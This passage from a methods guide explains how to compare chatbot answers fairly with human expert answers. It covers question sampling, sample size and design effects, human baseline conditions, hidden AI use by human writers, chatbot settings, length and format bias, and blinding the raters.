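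Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended and subjective questions, so its humanities questions are tasks like translating ancient Palmyrene script. Its humanities scores therefore can't be compared with those from a study in which historians wrote essays. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, so the overall score isn't an even average across fields. The repaired version probably leans even further towards the sciences, because Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. They generally classed flawed questions from more subjective subjects as uncertain.

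A sampling grid prevents this confusion by requiring the same types of question from every field, at the same levels of difficulty. This one has three types:

| Field | Explain something | Work through a case | Weigh a disputed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | Why is the sky blue? | How far will a car skid on a wet road at 80 km/h? | Should governments pay for a larger particle collider? |
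| Life sciences | How do vaccines train immune cells? | The fish in a pond died after a heatwave. What probably killed them? | Should biologists try to bring back extinct species? |
| Health | What does high blood pressure do to the body? | A patient with kidney disease wants a painkiller. Which should they avoid? | Should doctors offer every man over 50 a prostate test? |
| Social sciences | What causes inflation? | A city halves its bus fares. Who gains most? | Do minimum wages cost jobs? |
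| Humanities | What did the Peace of Westphalia settle? | A letter dated 1750 mentions a telegram. Is it genuine? | Was the First World War avoidable? |

Difficulty is the third dimension. The questions in the table are fairly common, and each needs a niche counterpart of the same type. ExpertQA has a suitable match for the blue-sky question, on why gallic acid has an affinity for a particular form of iron. Five fields, three types and two levels of difficulty make 30 cells. The researcher gives the experts in every field the same instructions, collects more questions than the study needs, and draws the same number at random from each cell.

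The experts also need a shared definition of "niche", because ten experts using their own definitions won't produce comparable levels. One solution is to ask two other specialists in each field to estimate what share of final-year students could answer each question. The definition shouldn't depend on whether a chatbot can answer the question, because that would again select questions that chatbots fail.

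Some testers already balance their questions by type. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests models, the company's main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The company has moved the original Humanity's Last Exam to its list of legacy tests.

A balanced grid doesn't reflect the mix of questions people really ask. People probably ask physicists for explanations far more often than for opinions on colliders. A researcher who knows the real proportions can weight the cells to match when estimating how a chatbot would do in practice, and keep the equal weights when comparing fields.

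### How many questions are enough

A study with 40 questions and 30 ratings of each has 1,200 ratings, which sounds like plenty. But ratings of the same question aren't independent. If the chatbot has misunderstood a question, most of the 30 raters will vote against it, and the thirtieth vote adds little to the first few. The usual correction is to divide the number of ratings by the design effect:

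design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of ratings per question and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two ratings of the same question. If *ρ* is 0, every rating counts in full. If *ρ* is 1, all the raters of a question agree, so 30 raters tell us no more than one.

With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 1,200 ratings are equivalent to 1,200/6.8, or about 176, independent ratings. The 95% margin of error for a win rate *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *n* = 176. For a win rate of 75%, this is about ±6 points. Treating all 1,200 ratings as independent would give ±2.4 points.

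More raters would hardly help, because their ratings can't count as more independent ratings than the number of questions divided by *ρ*, or 200 in this case. Even the contract law professors' 2,918 choices would count as only about 190.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but the contract law study helps show whether it is realistic. For a win rate *p*, two raters agree with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*). At Gemini's overall win rate, this implies a *ρ* of about 0.04 for hypotheticals, where the professors agreed about 65% of the time, and about 0.37 for policy questions, where they agreed about 77% of the time. The professors saw the same two answers, so the correlation would probably be lower between raters who saw different human answers to the same question. A researcher can estimate *ρ* in a pilot study before deciding how many questions to collect.

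The problem gets much worse when a study divides its questions among fields. Suppose each field has five questions with 128 ratings of each. The design effect is 26.4, so the field's 640 ratings count as only about 24. If the chatbot wins 60% of them, the margin of error is about ±20 points, giving a range of 40% to 80%. Even that is optimistic, because the formula works poorly with so few questions. The table shows other ways of dividing ratings among questions in one field, also with a win rate of 60% and *ρ* = 0.2.

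| Questions in the field | Ratings of each | Total ratings | Ratings they count as | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 128 | 640 | 24 | ±20 points |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 43 | ±15 points |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 86 | ±10 points |
| 64 | 10 | 640 | 229 | ±6 points |

Twelve questions with ten ratings each give a better estimate than five questions with 128 each, and need less than a fifth as many ratings in total. In the grid above, 24 questions per field means four in each cell and 120 in total. That is enough for a rough result in each field, but not for single cells, where the margin would be about ±25 points. Comparisons between fields are also less certain than they look in the table, because both estimates can be off. If two fields each have a margin of ±10 points, the margin for the difference between them is about ±15, so a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance.

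Raters cause a similar problem. If a few people make all the choices, one person's dislike of chatbots affects hundreds of ratings, and the formula above ignores this. To address this, Peskoff and Stewart used what they call an expert-blocked bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of experts, keeping each expert's ratings together, and recalculates the average. The spread of those averages gives the margin of error. Because each expert had also written the questions they rated, this method accounted for both kinds of correlation.

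## Obtaining the human and chatbot answers

Human answers are written under different conditions in different studies, so a chatbot that beats one human baseline could easily lose to another. The contract law professors had about three minutes for each answer and worked mostly from memory. The scientists who wrote answers to test OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from research papers, spent about an hour on each and could use search tools. The Reddit users in HC3 were unpaid, took as long as they liked and didn't know that anyone would compare their replies with a chatbot's.

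### Conditions for the human writers

The time allowed per task can by itself change whether humans or AI score higher. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI.

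Access to sources matters too. Margondai and colleagues also describe a test on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, in which an AI system made the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use a search engine or consult colleagues. Doctors would normally do both in such cases, so the 20% is weak evidence of how they perform at work. Equal conditions, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends, don't fully solve this problem, because a ban on looking things up hinders a person more than a chatbot that has already learned from much of the web.

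Pay and motive probably affect how hard people try, as does knowing that somebody will judge the result. The conditions can also favour the human answers. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of what a good answer should cover. For 33 of the questions, the question's writer also wrote an "ideal" answer. Other experts, who didn't know where each answer came from, ranked the human answer above those from all six frontier models 74% of the time. The human answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, while the best model met 61.9% across all 413 questions.

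The checklist result is unsurprising, because the writers' answers were marked against their own checklists. The writers had also revised each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller chatbot met no more than 60% of the checklist. The ranking is better evidence, although the experts who ranked the answers had also marked them against the checklists.

More expertise doesn't always make a human baseline harder to beat. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people and language models predicted a hidden contract term. Lawyers were right nearly 60% of the time. In one part of the study, the models outperformed the lawyers but only matched law students and lay readers. Readers therefore need to know exactly who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for the number of participants, how researchers recruited them, the testing conditions and any important differences between the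 human and AI tests.

### Average expert, best expert or panel

*How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that the choice of human baseline can change whether humans or AI score higher. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics questions, each with a definite answer. Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematicians 4.5 hours to solve 23 of them. The teams could use the internet but not generative AI, and the top three won cash prizes.

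OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the questions, more than the average team (19%) but fewer than the best teams (about 26%). Together, the eight teams solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right. Whether AI or the human mathematicians did better therefore depends on which human score is used. The best teams solved only one more question than o4-mini.

Epoch AI considers 35% too high, because that figure gives humans eight attempts at each question and the chatbot one. It considers 19% a little low, because no team had specialists in all four advanced topics. For these questions, it prefers an estimate of 20% to 30%, a range too wide to show whether the humans or the chatbot did better.

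The same problem arises when raters judge open answers. Suppose that three experts and a chatbot each answer four questions, and that the experts then meet and write one agreed answer to each. Raters score everything out of ten:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Panel | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

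The chatbot beats the individual experts in 8 of 12 comparisons, a win rate of 67%. Its win rate is 25% against Expert A, the best of the three. Against the panel it is 50%, because on questions 3 and 4 the panel agreed on a worse answer than its best member had written. If the researcher picks the best expert answer to each question, the chatbot's win rate is 0%.

The average expert is the right baseline for someone who wants to know what a typical professional would have told them. A hospital that already sends hard cases to a committee should compare the chatbot with the committee. Comparing the chatbot with the best expert shows whether it outperformed everyone in the study, but this baseline is inflated because whoever scores highest on a few questions probably had some luck. A researcher can correct for that by using half of the questions to identify the best expert and only the other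 half for the comparison. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends publishing each person's results, which lets readers calculate whichever baseline they need.

### Undisclosed AI use by human writers

Human answers are useful as a baseline only if humans wrote them. The most direct evidence on paid participants comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched 408 people's ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, the website where Malaviya and colleagues found their experts. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of 712,930 submissions, although 68% of the participants had used it at least once. The 1% includes submissions to studies that may have allowed it.

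Other results are less reassuring than the average for anyone commissioning expert answers. Help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. 5% of the participants were responsible for 64% of the cases, so one such person among 16 writers could affect a whole study. The researchers found 60 submissions that had a payment decision and where the instructions had clearly banned AI, and all 60 people were paid. The 1% figure may also be too low because it excludes other chatbots.

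Rates vary enormously between platforms. In Xu and Malkin (2026), *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a five-minute survey produced signs of AI use from 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-generated ones. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill it in.)

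Professional writers also use AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the detector Pangram flagged about 9% of new articles as at least partly AI-generated. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed using AI. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a similar lack of disclosure in Britain and Sweden, despite strong advice to be open about AI use. None of these studies examined specialists writing a human baseline, so the rate among them is unknown.

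Even a modest share of chatbot-written answers among the "human" ones distorts the result. Suppose a chatbot would win 75% of comparisons with genuine human answers, but 30% of the "human" answers come from an equally good chatbot. It will win only about half of those, so its measured win rate falls to 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50%, or 67.5%. Measured differences in style between human and chatbot answers also shrink.

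### Keeping AI out

The simplest precaution is to ask participants not to use AI. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of workers used AI to summarise a text. Asking them not to, and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 Prolific participants for suspected AI use when they made no such request and none of 50 when they did, but the difference could be chance. A request can't stop someone who intends to ignore it, and asking participants afterwards whether they used AI may not help either. None of the Prolific participants admitted using it, including the four who were flagged. Honest writers may also misunderstand a vague ban, so it should say whether grammar checkers and translation tools count.

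Recording keystrokes catches people who copy a question and paste in a finished answer, but not those who read an answer on a phone and type it out. Xu and Malkin think this is unlikely because it saves no time, which is plausible for a short opinion survey but not for a question that takes an hour to research. Blocking paste had mixed results on Mechanical Turk. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

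Another option is to use human answers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a significantly higher share of AI-generated responses in surveys carried out after 2022 than in earlier ones. But old answers can't cover new questions, and their facts may be out of date. If the answers were public, the chatbot may also have learned from them. Some may also have been copied from Wikipedia.

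Supervising the writers, in a room or over a shared screen, is the strongest safeguard against chatbot use, but it is expensive, and few specialists will sit through hours of it. Writers could also consult a chatbot beforehand, so the questions should stay secret until the session begins. Allowing web searches makes supervision harder, because search engines now often show an AI-generated summary above the results.

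Researchers can also check the human answers for chatbot use afterwards. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five experienced users was almost perfect at identifying AI-generated articles. Short answers give such a panel less evidence. Discarding every answer it flags can also make people and chatbots look more different than they are, because some may be genuine human answers that resemble a chatbot's. It is safer to report the results with and without the flagged answers, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) does for 92 flagged participants out of 1,500.

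Fewer experts may also be working without AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of that rise may come from greater openness about using AI, but a baseline without AI increasingly measures what experts can do alone rather than how they usually work.

### Settings for the chatbot

The chatbot's answers depend on their conditions as well. A researcher should fix these before generating any answers and report them all:

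| Setting | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The developer's exact identifier | One product name can cover several models |
| Date | The days on which the chatbot answered | The developer may change the model without changing its name |
| Access | Website, app or API (a direct connection for software) | A website may add its own instructions and tools |
| System prompt | The full text, or that there was none | It can set the length, tone and role |
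| Search and documents | Whether the chatbot could search, and any files it received | It may find facts that it would otherwise get wrong |
| Reasoning effort | The level chosen | More working before the answer can improve it |
| Samples | The number generated per question, and how the researcher chose one | Picking the best raises the win rate |

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) propose a 13-item checklist that covers most of these settings. They found that only 18.4% of the full papers they examined gave the date of testing. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% reported whether it was on.

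A model's name isn't enough to identify the version a study used. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, agree with a critic that "GPT-4" may refer to several versions that behave differently. Yet only 18 of the 30 studies reviewed in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* gave a version or access date. In 24 of the 30, researchers used the chatbot's public website.

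Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used ten chatbots' ordinary websites to reproduce what users see. They acknowledge that this mixes the model's effect with that of the product around it. Arnal and colleagues used APIs with no system prompt or tools, which isolates the model better, but most executives would probably use a chatbot that can search the web.

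### Picking the best of several answers

A chatbot usually generates a different answer each time it gets the same question, so a researcher who keeps only the best of several answers will raise the chatbot's win rate without making the chatbot any better. Suppose that a chatbot's and an expert's answers are equally good on average and vary equally in quality. With one answer each, the chatbot wins half the time. If the researcher generates four chatbot answers and keeps the best, the expert's answer and the four chatbot answers are all equally likely to be the best of the five, so the chatbot wins four times out of five. With *n* chatbot answers, its win rate is *n*/(*n* + 1).

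The real advantage is usually smaller, because a chatbot's answers to one question tend to resemble each other and the researcher won't always recognise the best one, but some advantage remains. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs, and 17% if a success in either run counted.

To keep the comparison fair, a researcher can use the chatbot's first answer or choose one of its answers at random. Alternatively, the researcher can select from both sides in the same way, for example by having each expert write four drafts and asking one person to choose the best expert draft and the best chatbot answer. Rewording the prompt until the answers look good is also a form of selection, so researchers should test prompts on questions that they won't use in the study.

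### How results age

Chatbots are often old by the time a comparison is published, as both were in the contract law study. In medical research, the average delay between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026 (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*). *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) reports a typical delay of about nine months in a hand-picked set of 40 publications.

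Slow publishing is only part of the reason. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, the trials used models no older than those in other studies.

Gringras and Salahshoor likewise found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, so the audit generally assumed one six months before publication. Among papers that gave a date, the gap was about a third as large.

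A result describes a named model at a particular date. A claim that specifies both, such as "Professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in August 2025", will stay true, but a general claim like "AI can't do this" may already be false by the time it is published. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts draw their conclusions about AI in general.

A researcher who has stored the questions, prompts, human answers and rating instructions can repeat the test on newer models, but someone still has to judge the new answers. Arnal and colleagues expect this to get harder as they lose access to their original experts. New raters may have different standards, so they should also judge some of the old pairs to show whether a change in the ratings comes from the chatbot or the raters. An LLM judge is cheaper, but its judgments need to be checked against people's for each new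 model.

Published questions and their human answers may also end up in a newer model's training data. Keeping some questions private helps. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used in its Tier 4 test, but Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Stored human answers can also go out of date. An expert's advice from 2024 may be rated below a chatbot's from 2026 only because the medical guidelines have changed. Repeating a comparison with a newer chatbot doesn't fix a weak human baseline, since the chatbot's answers would still be compared with the professors' three-minute answers.

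## Matching answer length and format

Researchers usually find that chatbots' answers are longer than people's. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), language models and students did the same exercises. The models' short answers were two to three times as long as the students', and their written reflections were about 3.5 to 5 times as long. Adding a paragraph takes a student much more time than it takes a chatbot.

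Length affects a comparison because raters often reward an answer for covering more, and length can reveal which answer came from a chatbot. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) read 59 of the explanations scientists gave for choosing one answer over another. Coverage was a key factor in 29% of them, ahead of relevance (23%), organisation (12%) and citations (9%).

Raters don't simply choose the longer answer, though. Yang and colleagues generated legal answers of deliberately different quality. The better answer in a pair was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, but raters chose the better answer only 66.9% of the time. In HC3's medical questions, the extra length of ChatGPT's answers seemed to count against them.

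The effect may also depend on who is judging. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers, who chose between two chatbots' answers to questions about scientific literature. In their statistical model, length had a coefficient of 0.141, where 0 would mean length made no difference. The coefficient was 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote, and 0.33 on Search Arena, a similar site for chatbots that search the web. Zhao and colleagues take the lower coefficient as a sign of less length bias, but their questions were different and they standardised the answers' format, so the voters' expertise may not be the whole reason.

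### Setting a word limit

The simplest remedy is to tell the chatbot how long its answer should be, as the contract law researchers did with their range of 50 to 108 words. An upper limit alone won't make answers equal in length. The prompts in *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, limited answers to 3,000 characters, but the lengths still varied widely. It is better to give the experts and the chatbot the same minimum and maximum, and then to count the words, because chatbots don't always follow length instructions.

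A limit can also change how good the answers are. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, a version of GPT-4. By definition, the baseline scores 50% against itself. Telling the same model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

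People judging the same answers might have reacted less strongly than the LLM judge. Still, a win rate under a 100-word limit measures how the chatbot compares with experts when given that limit. Most people don't set one, so the result may not be what a reader wants to know.

### Shortening answers afterwards

Asai and colleagues let their system, OpenScholar, write at its usual length and shortened the answers later. They tested two versions, one built on GPT-4o and one on a small model they had trained themselves. In their 2024 preprint, answers averaged 716 words for the GPT-4o version and 579 for the small model, compared with 290 for the experts. The paper reports these as 2.4 and 2.0 times the length of the experts' answers.

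For 50 randomly chosen questions, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the longer set of answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged about 333 words, close to the experts' length. Raters preferred the summary or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full answers (70.0% wins and 6.8% ties). Asai and colleagues conclude that OpenScholar's advantage doesn't come merely from longer answers.

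The evidence for this is weaker than the two similar percentages make it seem. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about ±12 points, so shortening could have lowered OpenScholar's result by ten points without the study detecting it. The 76.8% comes from all 108 questions rather than the same 50. Adding wins and ties together would also hide any wins that became ties. The researchers didn't shorten the answers from the small model, which had won only 50.8% of its comparisons and so had a smaller lead to lose.

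Another comparison in the preprint better supports their conclusion. GPT-4o without OpenScholar's literature search wrote answers averaging 281 words, and raters preferred these or called a tie in only 45.7% of cases. The OpenScholar summaries were just 50 words longer but did far better, so the literature the system found seems to matter more than answer length.

Another problem with shortening is that the editor may improve the text. On five-point scales, the summaries scored 4.6 for both coverage and relevance, while the full answers scored 4.38 and 4.30. The summaries are unlikely to have covered more, since more than half the words had been cut. GPT-4o may have removed digressions that obscured the main points, or these questions may have suited OpenScholar better. The experts' answers had no such editing, so a fairer test would use the same editor for both. Raters also often commented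 that both the summaries and the experts' answers needed more detail, so the length limit may have made the summaries less useful.

Ai2, one of the institutes behind OpenScholar, announced in February that Nature had accepted the paper (*Now in Nature*, 2026). The answer lengths in the published version seem to be different. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions of OpenScholar and 424 for the human answers, which makes OpenScholar's answers about 3.4 and 1.7 times as long. The figures for the shortening experiment above therefore apply only to the preprint. If the experts averaged 424 words, a 333-word summary would have been shorter than a typical expert answer, which would make the 75% more impressive.

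Researchers can standardise the human answers too. Aledhari and colleagues aimed for expert reference answers of 150 to 400 words, and raters then scored how faithfully each chatbot's answer matched the reference. This range limits how much the references vary in length, but the longest could still be more than twice as long as the shortest. The chatbots' answers had no length limit. In a side-by-side comparison, cutting or padding an expert's answer also makes it less representative of what the expert would have told someone.

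### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can also stratify by length, which means leaving every answer as it is and looking separately at the pairs that are close in length. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the definition of "close". An LLM judge compared two automated methods of answering questions from documents, and the table gives the win rate of one method, GADMEC.

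| Largest difference in length allowed | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 characters | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 100 characters | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |

When the answers are similar in length, GADMEC's lead disappears in computer science, but most of it remains in materials science. The researchers committed to the 200-character limit before seeing the results, so they could not choose a row based on its results.

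Stratifying also discards data. In materials science, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate was 50.5% to 66.8% for all pairs and 46.4% to 65.2% for pairs within 200 characters. The win rate barely changed, but the second interval includes 50%, so the result no longer ruled out an even contest.

The loss is worse when chatbots are compared with people, because few pairs may be close in length, and those few are unusual. An expert who writes as much as a chatbot may find the question especially interesting, and the win rate on such questions may not hold for the rest. *RPC-Bench* avoided this shortage by having many models answer each question, so the researchers could pick the three answers closest in length. Doing the same with human answers would require several experts per question.

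Another version of the method calculates the chatbot's win rate separately for pairs where its answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then averages the two rates. Suppose the chatbot's answer is longer in 95 of 100 pairs and wins 70 of these, or 74%. It wins two of the other five, or 40%. The average is 57%. If a single rater had voted the other way and the chatbot had won three of the five, the average would be 67%. Dubois and colleagues warn about this instability.

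### Adjusting for length statistically

Dubois and colleagues preferred a regression, which uses all the pairs to estimate what the win rate would have been at equal lengths. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In simplified notation, their formula is:

log-odds of a win = *a* + *b* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *c* × *g*

Here *a* is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the fifth hundred. The coefficient *b* measures how strongly length affects the choice. The difficulty of the instruction is *g*, and *c* allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

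After fitting the formula, the researchers set *d* to zero, which removes the length term. They then convert what is left back into a win rate for each instruction and average these rates.

For example, suppose a chatbot wins 75% of comparisons and its answers are 150 words longer than the experts'. The log-odds of winning are ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If the regression attributes 0.6 of this to the extra words, the remaining 0.5 corresponds to a length-adjusted win rate of about 62%. This result is sensitive to the estimated effect of length. The adjusted win rate would be 69% if length contributed 0.3, and 55% if it contributed 0.9.

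In AlpacaEval, the adjustment made it much harder to raise a score by writing longer answers. The GPT-4 version that had scored between 22.9% and 64.3% depending on its instructions now scored between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's model rankings and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's rankings are based on people's votes, which also favour longer answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the adjustment removed the bias completely.

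The method needs both long and short answers from each source. If every chatbot answer is longer than every human one, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of the source. The software will usually print an adjusted win rate anyway, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for the problem, according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). That paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when the data lack them.

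Adjusting for length can also raise the scores of short answers that are simply bad. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that had clearly beaten the baseline at a similar length. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but a basic version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Restricting the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Something similar could happen if honest experts write two lines when they don't know the answer and a full paragraph when they do. The regression may then attribute their losses to short answers rather than lack of knowledge.

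### The HealthBench length penalty

Length matters with rubrics as well, since a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion. HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's rubric-based test of how well chatbots help clinicians. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

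OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the rate comes from running several OpenAI models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the effect of length. The deduction is 2.99 points per 500 characters on the original HealthBench, but only 0.20 on a version called HealthBench Consensus. A researcher therefore can't use the figure of 1.47 for a different set of questions, and a rate based on OpenAI's models may not suit human experts either.

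The penalty can change which model comes first. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9 before the penalty. After it, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and Astra 58.3. OpenAI publishes both scores and the average length, so readers can see the penalty's effect.

A linear length adjustment can't be right for very short answers. On HealthBench Hard, the deduction is 3.92 points per 500 characters. If answers kept gaining points at that rate as they got shorter, an empty answer would earn nearly 16 points.

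### When extra length is useful

The main objection to all these remedies is that the extra words may make an answer better. For example, a longer answer to a contract law question may cover an important exception. OpenAI concedes that this objection applies to its own penalty.

An experiment doesn't necessarily solve this. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of their weaker legal answers to be longer than the excellent ones, then asked the original raters to judge the pairs again. They caution that the new answers may have differed in quality as well as length, and that longer answers may contain more useful analysis, so the experiment can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

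Researchers should report the win rate with and without matching, along with the average and spread of answer lengths in both sets. The unmatched rate shows which answers raters prefer as people would normally receive them, and the matched rate shows how much of that preference remains at similar lengths. If the two rates are close, length probably doesn't explain the preference. If they are far apart, the difference could be due to padding or useful detail, and researchers have to check the content of the longer answers to find out which.

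A stronger design collects a short and a full answer to every question from both the expert and the chatbot. Suppose that the chatbot's win rates are as follows:

| | Against the expert's short answer | Against the expert's full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's short answer | 60% | 45% |
| Chatbot's full answer | 75% | 62% |

A study that compared only full chatbot answers with short expert ones would find that the chatbot wins 75% of comparisons. When both answers are short or both are full, the chatbot wins about 60%, so its lead is real but smaller. The table also shows that experts do better when they write more, which readers could not see from a single adjusted figure. This design takes more of the experts' time, but it provides the long and short answers from each source that a regression needs.

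### Headings, lists and citations

Formatting can also influence raters and give away an answer's source. Chatbots often use headings, bullet points and bold text, which people rarely use in short written answers. In one pair of answers from the OpenScholar preprint, about cooling levitated nanoparticles, the chatbot put a key term in bold and the expert used no bold.

Zhao and colleagues told the chatbots in SciArena to write plain text, then had another language model make the format consistent. That model could also change the wording, so a researcher who copies this approach should compare the text before and after. The risk is greater with human answers, because once a chatbot rewrites an expert's answer, it is no longer fully human. A simple program or a person can remove bold text and headings without changing the sentences. Aledhari and colleagues avoided the problem by having their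 experts' reference answers written in neutral prose, with no bullet points or headings.

Removing structure can also make an answer worse. Numbered steps help someone follow a laboratory procedure, and a table may be the best way to compare five drugs. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, mostly on engineering, and identified clear structure as a strength. For questions like these, it is fairer to let both sides use lists and tables and to give the human writers a text editor that makes them easy to produce.

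Citations need a separate decision because they are part of the content. On Search Arena, users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The researchers on SciArena favoured answers with supporting citations (0.155) and disfavoured those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154), while the number of citations hardly mattered. An AI model decided which citations supported the text, so some citations may be mislabelled.

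Specialist raters may notice that a source is weak or doesn't exist, so a researcher should keep the citations for them and put them all in one style. For general readers, it may be better to remove the citations and have someone check them separately. A shared style won't hide how many citations an answer has. In the OpenScholar preprint, the experts cited six papers per answer on average, and the version of OpenScholar built on the small model cited almost 22.

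## Blinding the raters and testing the blind

Even when two answers match in length and format, the comparison can be unfair if raters know which one came from a chatbot. Some people mark down anything they think a machine wrote, and others are impressed by it. Blinding hides the source from raters. It takes several steps, and researchers can check afterwards how well it worked.

### How to blind a comparison

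The researcher first removes signatures, personal greetings, and phrases that name the source, such as "as an AI" or "speaking as a physicist". The same written rule should apply to expert and chatbot answers, and the researcher should keep the originals so that others can check the edits. Clues that are part of the answer are better left in, even though this weakens the blind. For example, "In my clinic we usually wait two weeks" reveals a human writer, but deleting it would also delete advice.

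Both answers need the same typeface, spacing and column width. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built their own display for this purpose. Doctors used it to compare answers from three frontier models and OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The team collected OpenEvidence's answers through its API because text copied from a website can be cut short or include stray formatting.

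A computer should then randomly choose which answer in each pair goes on the left. If the chatbot's answer is always on the left as Answer A, a rater who recognises it once knows the source of every other answer. The EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, guidance on reporting clinical trials, warns about fixed codes for the same reason. Random placement also prevents raters who tend to choose the left-hand answer from favouring the expert or the chatbot.

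People shouldn't rate their own answers, because they would recognise them. In a small field, they may also recognise a close colleague's. If raters know that every pair contains one human answer and one chatbot answer, they need to recognise only one to identify both. Including some pairs of two human answers and some of two chatbot answers prevents this. The contract law study included pairs of two chatbot answers but no pairs of two human answers.

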